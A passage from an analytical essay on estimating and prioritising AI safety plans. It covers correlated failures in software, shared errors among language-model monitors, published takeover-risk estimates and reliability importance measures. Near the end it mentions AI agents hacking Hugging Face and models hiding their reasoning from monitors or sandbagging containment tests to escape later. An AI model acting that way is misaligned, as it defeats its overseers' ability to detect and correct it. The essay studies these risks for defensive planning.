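Engineers have been measuring joint failure in software for decades. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, they ran it on a million more and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program.

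Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 tests with joint failures if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented these faults.

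Knight and Leveson suggested that, besides shared difficulty, testing might explain why failures coincide, since it may remove unusual faults and leave the common ones. If the same is true of AI, a set of safety methods that has passed every test might have fewer failures than before testing, but a larger share of them might be common to several methods.

They warned that their result might not extend to other programs, because students wrote theirs and none was longer than about 1,000 lines. They did not conclude that using separately written versions never works, but they recommended delaying its use in systems where failure could kill people.

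In the 2026 repetition, Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five AI coding systems, which ran 23 models between them and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several of the coding systems.

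Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. Most of this benefit came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. 27 of the other programs never failed. Of the 17,296 groups of three, 68% had no failures. The published averages imply about 416 failures for each remaining group, and the worst group had 419. So voting could remove mistakes that only one program made, but when two of the three shared a mistake, nearly all the failures it caused remained.

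Shape of Code's recalculation gives different expected numbers for each language but reaches the same conclusion. Still, both experiments used a single specification, and the 2026 result depends heavily on one geometrical trap in it. Another specification might contain several traps or none.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, using 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three ways of prompting. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of that possible improvement, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30%.

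With five programs, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but it would have risen to about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt, so asking one model to solve a problem in several ways is a poor substitute for asking several models. Nogueira and colleagues also examined the code by hand and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault. Counting joint failures on a fixed set of tests can therefore miss some shared faults.

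Their figures suggest how much correlated failures might weaken a safety plan. In the illustrative plan, an independent backup that works half the time raises L2 from 0.6 to 0.8. If the backup provided only 43% of that gain, L2 would be 0.686 and the plan's chance of success would be 0.346 instead of 0.403, about the same as with the earlier example of a backup that failed in 80% of the cases where debate failed. At 30% of the gain, the plan's chance of success would be 0.333. These results are only illustrative, because the 43% comes from majority votes on programming problems, whereas L2 holds if either method works.

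These software experiments cannot show how strongly the failures of two alignment methods are correlated. The testers could check the programs against a reference program or a set of correct answers, and the programs had no incentive to fail. A future AI system might know more than its testers and might also have an incentive to fail.

### Mistakes that language models share

Many safety proposals use one model to check another, which works better if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard the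 figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more on both leaderboards. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and, where they had the data, shared designs. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often the second model fails when the first does. If two monitors both miss a dangerous action, it doesn't matter whether they missed it for the same reason. Random guessing is also a low baseline. Question writers usually include tempting wrong answers, so two people who both got a question wrong would probably also agree more often than chance.

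Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy in a different way. They built on a measure of how far two models agree beyond what chance would produce:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. If they agreed on 91%, k would be 0.5. The refined version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each answer.

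Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. They also found that an AI judge gives higher scores to models that resemble the judge, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues observed that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. In the debate sketch, the model that imitates human judges may reward mistakes it shares with the debaters.

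More capable models can fail together less often even if they are more similar, because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose two weaker models each fail 30% of the time, and the second fails in 40% of the cases where the first does. They fail together 12% of the time. Two stronger models that each fail 10% of the time, with an overlap of 60%, fail together only 6% of the time. The stronger pair is safer, but its second model catches only 40% of the first one's failures, compared with 60% in the weaker pair. A plan that assumed independence would expect joint failures 9% of the time for the weaker pair and 1% for the stronger pair, so it would overestimate the stronger pair's safety by more.

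Errors in the tests' answer keys could also explain part of the trend. Good models will agree on correct answers that the key marks as wrong, so they will seem to share mistakes. This would not explain all of Kim and colleagues' results, because they found the same pattern when they compared models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings, though human ratings are subjective.

A second group, Kim and colleagues, reported the same finding, but they describe the two projects as concurrent, so neither was designed to check the other. Both projects cover models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Finding out whether the trend continued in the much more capable models of 2026 would take a new measurement, and a result from exam questions might not apply to judgements about deception or sabotage.

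Combining different kinds of method may help more than combining models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports tests of stacked checks on AI agents' actions. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked and together missed 5.2%, while a set of fixed rules and one judge together missed 1.3%.

### Separate organisations with shared dependencies

Safety standards often rely on a separate organisation to make checking independent. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that this is no longer enough when both organisations use AI. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 specifies technical, managerial and financial independence between a developer and its checker. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still adapt the same base model or train their models on the same public data.

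Ghanem lists six things that a system and its checker may share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure, tools, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing a different vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestry, but usually not the data. A check that doesn't use a learned model, such as a mathematical proof, avoids more of the shared causes, but only for the faults it covers. If the written specification is wrong, an unsafe system can pass every check against it.

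Dependencies outside the models could have the same effect. For example, if two AI companies hired the same contractor to run their safety tests, a flaw in the contractor's test environment could mislead both. An outside review that used those results would not be a separate layer of protection against that flaw.

Ghanem proposes measuring how independent a checker is from a particular developer by comparing how often the checker misses the developer's flaws with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a checker missed 30% of the developer's flaws and 10% of the independent ones, the ratio would be 3, and multiplying the developer's failure rate by the checker's 10% miss rate would understate the chance of a flaw getting through by a factor of three. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together, but nobody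 has measured this across all three roles.

Developers using the debate plan could apply this measurement to its "checker" model, which looks for faked research. They could collect fake papers from the research agent and from people or unrelated models, then compare how often the checker missed each kind. The agent and the checker come from the same model, so the checker might miss the agent's fakes more often than others. A ratio near 1 between the two miss rates would therefore be reassuring. But the agent would be writing these fakes on request, and they might differ from those it would write if it wanted to mislead its developers.

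Very low failure rates are even harder to establish. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability levels life-critical software needs. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 cases, independence implies that they fail together once in a million. They could fail together 30 times as often as that, and a test of 10,000 cases would still have about a 74% chance of showing no joint failures. A safety plan that relies on such a low joint rate therefore needs another reason to expect the layers to fail in different cases, and developers would have to check that the reason still holds whenever they replace the underlying model.

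## What do published estimates say about whole plans?

No published estimate appears to calculate a whole plan's chance of success from the maturity of the research on each part. Most instead give the chance of a disaster or compare strategies in words. Their numbers come from the writers' judgement.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can no longer control. The estimate uses six premises, each given a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, as the chain rule requires.

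The premises are about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Chance that this premise is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 35% |
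| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

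The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. The last column follows from Carlsmith's figures and adds up to the other 95%.

All six of Carlsmith's premises must be true for the catastrophe to happen, so doubt about any of them lowers the estimated risk. Cutting each probability by a tenth brings the estimate to 2.7%. The same cut to each link of the illustrative plan lowers its chance of success from 0.302 to 0.198. General scepticism about claims concerning future AI therefore reduces the risk Carlsmith's calculation gives, but it also reduces a safety plan's estimated chance of success.

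The six premises work like layers of protection, because any one of them being false is enough to prevent this kind of catastrophe. But about half of the protection, 48 of the 95 percentage points, comes from the chance that APS systems prove infeasible or that nobody has a strong reason to build them, and that half doesn't come from any safety plan. If we assume that APS systems are feasible and that people have a strong reason to build them, Carlsmith's other four figures give a risk of 9.9%.

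The 65% for the first premise draws on forecasts of AI progress, including several investigations at Open Philanthropy. The other figures are Carlsmith's own judgements. The state of alignment research matters mainly for the third premise. Carlsmith expects trouble because developers select systems for how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding what the systems aim for. But he also thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems before release. His 40% for this premise covers every alignment method, so a new result about debate could change it only if he made the overall judgement again.

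*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides the subject into separate claims and maps them onto Carlsmith's premises. One claim is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training. The claims describe how AI could become dangerous, so the mapping doesn't assess the methods that might prevent that danger.

Carlsmith puts little weight on the exact total. It ranges from about 1% to 40% when he uses low and high values for each premise, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he is thinking about. He suspects that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, and notes that the people he discusses the subject with most are already worried about it. As a partial check on the multiple-stage fallacy, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he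 was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises. He also regards any such total as a lower bound because, for example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak.

### When success is the chain

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, puts the chance of disaster above 90% within our lifetimes. In his argument, it is success that needs many things to go right. He lists sixteen requirements, which fall into three groups:

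- The world has to allow some workable way of using advanced AI for good. A leading developer has to know of it, accept it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
- Alignment researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and may have to do much of the work before there is an advanced system to study.
- Inside the developer, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and the team must not split up or leak its technology.

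Soares does not assign probabilities to these requirements or multiply them together. He accepts that they are correlated, since a civilisation that could meet one could probably meet others. As an illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is highly competent, in which case each requirement holds with probability 0.95. Otherwise each holds with probability 0.5. All sixteen then hold about 4.4% of the time. If they were independent, each with the average probability of 0.545, all sixteen would hold about 0.006% of the time.

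So once the chance of success is close to the chance that Soares is wrong about human competence, adding more requirements does little to lower it. He thinks the chance that he is wrong is small, and cites the US government's response to COVID-19. He also thinks most alignment work doesn't engage with the problems that would prove lethal.

The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Supporters of this assumption point to the program AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 surpassed some 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself. Go has fixed rules, though, and a program can easily practise it millions of times, so the example is weaker evidence about a conflict in the physical world.

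Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares is about what happens after a plan fails, so they could agree on a plan's chance of success and still disagree about how much danger it leaves. Suppose APS systems arrive and the illustrative plan, with its 0.302 chance of success, is the only one anyone has. By Carlsmith's last three figures, about a quarter of failures would end in catastrophe (0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.247), so the risk of catastrophe would be 17%. If nearly every failure is fatal, as Soares expects, the risk would be close to 70%.

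Disaster can happen without all of Carlsmith's premises being true, and success can happen without all of Soares's requirements being met. Soares mentions one route to success in which accurate computer emulations of human brains arrive before advanced AI. He also says that good enough technical solutions might make up for poor coordination or a badly run team.

Alex Lintz, who discussed the model with Soares, developed a proposal around this kind of trade-off. Its three pillars are technical alignment, good decisions about deployment, and coordination between developers. Strong success on one pillar reduces the need for the others. If alignment methods were cheap and reliable, even careless competitors might use them. If developers agreed to wait, researchers would have longer to solve a hard alignment problem.

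This makes the pillars something between links and layers. Suppose each pillar independently turns out weak with probability 0.3, adequate with probability 0.5 and strong with probability 0.2. If success requires all three to be at least adequate, the probability of success is 0.34. If each strong pillar can also make up for one weak one, the probability rises to 0.56. Treating the pillars as three links would then be too pessimistic, but treating them as full backups for each other would mean assuming that one strong pillar can make up for two weak ones.

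### How much difference political will makes

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how misalignment risk changes with the time and effort available for safety. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations, from the most political will to the least.

| Plan | Who acts | What they can use for safety |
|---|---|---|
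| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled increase in AI capabilities |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company with little support | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost no dedicated effort |

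Plans C and D both work towards a handoff, in which AI systems take over the work of keeping later systems safe. Under Plan C, the handoff would be rapid and perhaps "janky". Under Plan D, the team would try to get as much safety research as possible from the AI systems and prepare for a handoff that was at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E, the main task would be to create more political will.

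Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Each figure assumes that the plan's situation occurs, so an overall estimate also needs the probability of each situation. For example, moving one percentage point of probability from E to A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points. Plan A has the lowest risk, but after considering both the risks and the probabilities, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, in which the staff and leaders of AI companies have a large role.

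Greenblatt's risk figures suggest that a link's probability depends on how long researchers have before the plan needs it, as well as on how mature the research is today, though he does not build the figures from a confidence in each method. In the illustrative plan, suppose developers are equally likely to have years or months to prepare. L2 holds with probability 0.8 and L3 with 0.85 if they have years, but these fall to 0.4 and 0.55 if they have months. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.7, but if L1 and L4 stay the same, the plan's chance of success is 0.49 with years and 0.16 with months.

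His estimates also deserve some weight because, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he was the second most accurate of 413 entrants who made forecasts about AI in 2025. Those forecasts could be checked within a year, but nobody can yet check an estimate of takeover risk.

Two projects from 2026 develop parts of this scheme. *Introducing Plan A* presents a scenario that relies on a joint system of AI regulation between the United States and China, so most of that plan depends on that one part. A separate roadmap covers a responsible AI company in a Plan C situation. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reports that the roadmap includes many notes on how decisions should change if events don't go as expected, and that its writers call it a very rough draft.

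### Four strategies and what they need

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. Both work on MIRI's technical governance team and share Soares's view that loss of control is the default outcome. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and probably use it. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build superhuman AI first. In "Light-Touch", governments leave most decisions to companies, much as they do now. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival powers keep AI weak by threatening to damage each other's projects.

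They rate each response on four risks:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings mostly follow from the scenario descriptions, and Barnett and Scher do not attach probabilities to them. The accompanying conditions are more useful for estimating a plan's chances.

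The US National Project depends on seven conditions. The United States would have to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, get past any limits on hardware or software, avoid building misaligned systems, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent an abuse of power at home. As an illustration, if the conditions were independent and each had a probability of 0.9, all seven would hold 48% of the time. However, some of them depend heavily on others. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that a US victory would not last if the systems were misaligned, because the systems would end up with the power.

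Threat of Sabotage requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Those governments must also detect and stop a dangerous project before it gives its owner a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher think this may be possible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that the situation could change.

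They know of no credible account of how Light-Touch could remain stable. They expect governments to step in once AI matters enough to national security, and they doubt that defensive technology could keep up with misuse, since biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against.

An off switch would need international agreements, ways to verify compliance, and control over the specialised chips that AI requires. MIRI thinks chip controls are promising because few suppliers make the chips, but much less promising if the supply chain expands before controls are in place. Building the whole system could take years, so Barnett and Scher want countries to start before they agree on whether to halt. They argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the option to halt.

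MIRI concludes that a global halt is the only sufficient response. The ratings only partly support this conclusion, because they describe how safe each scenario would be once it was in place. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but that difficulty does not affect its four risk ratings. A decision-maker would also need to know how likely an attempt at a halt is to succeed and what would happen if it failed halfway.

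Barnett and Scher also say that a halt is not a complete strategy, because researchers would still have to learn how to build advanced AI safely, perhaps over decades, before development could resume. The halt would give every alignment link more time to mature, much as Greenblatt's Plan A would, but it would not replace those links.

### Plans with several routes

In its coverage of different futures, Barnett and Scher's report is the broadest published plan, according to Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*. Most plans are "depth-first", meaning that they follow one path whose steps each depend on some condition. Dickens's example is Google's plan from April 2025, which he considers the best from any leading AI company. He names eight conditions that it needs:

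- AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace.
- There is enough time to find protections after stronger capabilities appear.
- Google, or somebody else, can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests bring out dangerous capabilities where they exist.
- Developers can align the AI that will help with alignment research, or can easily spot its misalignment, or can manage without aligning it.
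- Google devotes enough computing power to alignment when more profitable uses are available.
- An AI able to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
- An AI below superhuman level can solve alignment at all.

Dickens doesn't assign probabilities to these conditions, but he argues that they are much less likely to be true together than separately. For example, if eight independent conditions each had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time. The fifth condition is more likely to hold than it seems because any of three alternatives would satisfy it, and Dickens would like more conditions like it.

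A "breadth-first" plan would have several routes from the start. For example, action X might need only condition A, action Y only B, and action Z only C, so the plan would survive the failure of any two conditions. Google's plan has some breadth, since it tries to make the model safe and also to limit the harm if that fails. Dickens wants more breadth, and suggests that the law should require AI companies to have plans for a list of different futures, such as slow and fast growth in AI capabilities.

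One benefit he expects is that people could see which route to success needs the fewest conditions and concentrate on it. In a footnote, he adds that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to a route's chances, which depend on the conditions' joint probability. A route that needs two independent conditions, each with probability 0.5, has a 25% chance of success, while one that needs five, each with probability 0.9, has a 59% chance. This caveat applies to his claim that Off Switch and Halt depends on the fewest conditions in Barnett and Scher's report, because some of those conditions, such as lasting agreement between rival powers, may be among the hardest to meet.

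Dickens also thinks breadth matters most at the top level, in the choice between whole strategies, because the first branches carry the most probability. In the illustrative plan, adding a second whole plan was better than adding backups for individual links only when those backups usually failed along with the links they protected. Alignment methods that share as many failure modes as those in Dung and Mai's comparison could well fail together that often.

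Some whole strategies also exclude each other. The United States cannot halt frontier AI development while racing to finish first, so a halt could back up a national project only if the government noticed the danger early enough to switch. The open research questions that Barnett and Scher consider most important include how a national project would recognise that its strategy was too dangerous, and what safety plan would let it either succeed or safely notice that it should stop.

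### What AI developers publish

Developers know more about their own systems than outside forecasters do, but they mostly describe overall risk in words. In its 2026 system cards, the reports it issues with new models, Anthropic rates alignment risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5. The change suggests that risk went up, but one person might take "low" to mean 1% and another 10%. The ratings are also for current models, so they do not estimate whether a plan for much more capable models will work.

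Company policies use similar language. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of several developers, quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced those risks to "acceptable levels". The requirement doesn't give a number for "acceptable", so nobody can check whether the combined protections meet it.

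OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since July 2026, when its AI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In September it proposed guidelines with three parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

- *Alignment training* aims to stop models from learning to cheat. Developers would clean up the training tasks and penalise attempts to exploit them.
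- *Containment* keeps models inside isolated test environments, which developers would strengthen by having partly trained models attack them.
- *Monitoring* looks for misaligned actions as they happen. An alert would call a member of staff and automatically pause the affected run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, not the model's later use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

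OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has since introduced safety cases and now organises its protections into four layers. It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned, and more on alignment and system-level controls once people are using the model. At each stage it evaluates whether "the combined protections are sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. Internal safety advisers may review the decision, and a board committee may oversee it.

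That is a judgement about the whole set of layers, which is more useful than judging each one separately. But neither the September guidelines, as reported, nor OpenAI's account of its four layers gives a probability that the layers will work in combination. Some of the layers also affect each other. Monitors partly rely on the reasoning a model writes as it works. If training penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to hide it, so better results in alignment training could make monitoring less effective. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to prevent this by keeping the model's reasoning hidden from the automated graders that score it.

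The containment tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated environments, but a model could deliberately underperform in the test so that it can escape later, which would make the environment look more secure than it is. OpenAI could learn more about the combined protection from containment and monitoring by recording how often its monitors catch agents that have already broken out of an environment.

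## Which gap is worth filling first?

Research funders should start with the gap where a given amount of work would most raise the plan's chance of success. This may not be the link with the least support, because some weak links are very hard to improve, and improving others does little good until another gap is filled too.

### Measuring how much one part matters

An *importance measure* quantifies how much a plan's chance of success changes when one link or layer changes. *Birnbaum importance*, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is the change in a system's chance of success per unit change in the reliability of one part, while the other parts stay the same. If h is the system's chance of success and pᵢ is the reliability of part i, the Birnbaum importance of part i is the partial derivative ∂h/∂pᵢ.

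Rausand's *Component Importance* gives two other ways to calculate it when the parts are independent. One is to subtract the plan's chance of success if part i fails from its chance if part i works. The other is to find the probability that part i is critical, meaning that the other parts are in a state where the plan's success depends on part i.

In a chain, a link is critical when all the others hold, so its importance is the product of the other links' confidences. This equals h/pᵢ, where h is the confidence in the whole chain and pᵢ is the confidence in link i. Since h is the same for every link, the link with the lowest confidence has the highest importance, and an equal absolute improvement helps most there.

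The illustrative plan succeeds with probability 0.302. Dividing this by L2's confidence of 0.6 gives L2 an importance of 0.504, so raising that confidence by 0.1 adds 0.050 to the plan's chance of success.

| Link | Illustrative confidence | Birnbaum importance | Gain from raising it by 0.1 | Gain from making it certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: training makes good debaters | 0.9 | 0.336 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
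| L2: good debaters are mostly honest | 0.6 | 0.504 | 0.050 | 0.202 |
| L3: the honesty lasts | 0.7 | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.130 |
| L4: the setting tolerates errors | 0.8 | 0.378 | 0.038 | 0.076 |

The last column is the *improvement potential*, which is the link's importance multiplied by the doubt in it. L2 has six times the improvement potential of L1 because both its importance and its doubt are higher.

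The list of gaps should also include missing steps. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording a missing step as an unsupported "something missing here" side-claim. Here, the side-claim that the four links are enough has an illustrative probability of 0.9. Raising it to 1 would add 0.030 to the plan's chance of success, almost as much as perfecting L1.

Nuclear safety analysts often use two ratios based on the chance of failure:

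- *Risk achievement worth* is the chance of failure if the part has failed, divided by the present chance of failure.
- *Risk reduction worth* is the present chance of failure divided by the chance of failure if the part were certain to work.

In the illustrative plan, every link has a risk achievement worth of 1/0.698, or 1.43, because losing any link makes the plan fail. The risk reduction worths are 1.05, 1.41, 1.23 and 1.12, which rank the links in the same order as improvement potential does.

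Rausand considers risk achievement worth useful for judging features that somebody might remove. For example, if L2 had the independent backup that works half the time, dropping the backup would raise the plan's chance of failure from 0.597 to 0.698, a ratio of 1.17. Risk reduction worth is more useful for deciding what to improve.

### Why the stronger layer can be the better investment

If two independent layers with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ protect a link, the chance that at least one works is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The importance of the first layer is 1 − p₂, the chance that the second fails. The plan depends more often on the stronger layer because its partner is more likely to fail, so an equal absolute improvement is worth more there. For any number of independent layers, a formula from the Norwegian university NTNU gives a layer's importance as the chance that all the layers fail divided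 by the chance that that layer fails.

Suppose L2 holds if either debate or the independent backup works, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Raising debate's probability by 0.1 raises L2's from 0.80 to 0.85, while raising the backup's by 0.1 raises L2's to 0.84. The plan's probability of success rises by 0.025 in the first case and 0.020 in the second.

Improving the stronger layer reduces joint failure more, because the same absolute improvement removes a larger share of that layer's failures. If two layers fail independently, one 10% of the time and the other 50%, they fail together 5% of the time. Cutting the first layer's failure rate by five percentage points halves it and lowers joint failure to 2.5%. Cutting the second layer's rate by five points reduces it by only a tenth and lowers joint failure to 4.5%.

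When the proportional cut is the same, it doesn't matter which layer gets it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, use this to compare three kinds of protection. A threat has to start a catastrophe, then spread it around the world, then kill everyone. If c, g and e are the probabilities of these steps, each given the earlier ones, the probability of extinction is

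p = c × g × e

Halving any one of the three probabilities halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which probability they could halve the most times with their money. For example, a catastrophe caused by a large asteroid would very probably be global, so g is close to 1 and hard to reduce. Money would do more good if spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. When every layer can be improved, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget across all of them, because returns diminish as the easy improvements run out. A small budget may run out before it is worth moving to a second layer.

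Equal proportional increases in confidence are worth the same for any link in a chain, but halving the doubt is worth more for some links than for others. In the illustrative plan, halving the doubt in L2 would add 0.101 to the chance of success, while halving the doubt in L1 would add only 0.017.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers, which can matter a great deal. In the earlier illustration with possibly biased judges, debate failed 40% of the time, and debate and its backup failed together 32% of the time. If researchers eliminated all the debate failures that happen when judges are unbiased, debate's failure rate would fall to 35%, but the joint failure rate would fall only to 31.5%. The remaining debate failures would all involve biased judges, and the backup fails in 90% of those cases. A funder who looked only at debate's failure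 rate would greatly overestimate the benefit.

### Gaps that are worth more together

Raising L2 and L3 by 0.1 each adds 0.101 to the illustrative plan's chance of success, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, 0.094. Each improvement makes the other more valuable because L2 and L3 each matter only when the other holds.

The effect is much larger when both gaps are wide. Suppose L2 and L3 each had an illustrative confidence of 0.1, so that the plan had less than a 1% chance of success. Raising either one to 0.9 would add 0.058 to that chance, while raising both would add 0.576, ten times as much. A funder who assessed the two projects separately might reject both, even if together they were the best use of the money. A safety case sketch with its holes marked can show funders which projects depend on each other.

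For layers, the gains from separate improvements overlap. In the illustrative plan, the independent backup for L2 adds 0.101 and raising debate's reliability by 0.1 adds 0.050, but doing both adds only 0.126, because the backup already covers some of the cases that better debate would fix.

The correlated backup, which fails in 80% of the cases where debate fails, adds 0.040. Raising L2 or L3 by 0.1 adds more than that, and raising L1 or L4 by 0.1 adds less. The difference between 0.040 and 0.101 supports Dung and Mai's advice to prioritise techniques that fail under different conditions.

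Sometimes the best target is a shared condition that isn't on the list of links. When L2 and L3 both depended on unbiased judges, the plan's chance of success was 0.356. Raising the probability of unbiased judges from 0.5 to 0.6 would lift it to 0.408, a gain of 0.052, which is slightly more than the gain from raising any single link's probability by 0.1.

Shared conditions also make importance harder to define. Rausand warns that the derivative formula requires independent parts, so it cannot be used with common-cause failures. Miziuła and Navarro point out in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that definitions of importance which agree for independent parts become different concepts when the parts are dependent.

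Making L2 certain without changing the judges would raise the illustrative plan's chance of success from 0.356 to 0.504, which is the relevant figure for deciding which link to strengthen. Learning from a test that L2 held would instead raise the chance to 0.594, because the result would also be evidence that the judges were unbiased.

### What the same effort would buy

Importance measures leave out cost. As PTC notes, a slight improvement to a turbine blade is likely to cost much more than a better O-ring, so engineers should treat the measures as guides.

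To account for how hard each link is to improve, a funder can multiply the link's importance by the improvement a fixed budget would buy. Suppose a grant could raise L1 by 0.08 or L2 by 0.03. Raising L1 would add 0.027 to the illustrative plan's chance of success, compared with 0.015 for L2. L1 is the better choice even though it is already the strongest link. L2 would be better only if the grant could raise it by more than about 0.053.

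Rausand's *credible improvement potential* measures this using the best part that engineers could realistically obtain, rather than a perfect one. For research, the improvement should be averaged over the possible results. A project with a 10% chance of raising L2 by 0.3 is worth as much as one certain to raise it by 0.03, if nothing else in the plan changes. Funders who want to maximize the plan's chance of success therefore have no reason to avoid projects that will probably fail, provided the possible gain is large enough.

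PTC also says that improving a component is generally cheaper early in its development, when its reliability is low. If the same holds for alignment research, weak links would have higher importance and also be cheaper to improve. But a link may be weak because nobody knows how to improve it. Robust guarantees against exploration hacking, for example, may need a new idea that more funding would not reliably produce.

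An error in one confidence can change the ranking. If L1's confidence were 0.5 instead of the generous 0.9, its importance would still be 0.336, but L2's would fall from 0.504 to 0.280, and L1 would become the most valuable link to improve by a fixed amount. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating each part's importance, and then looking for better data on the most important parts. Here, a better estimate of L1's confidence could change which project gets funded.

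### What researchers would fund

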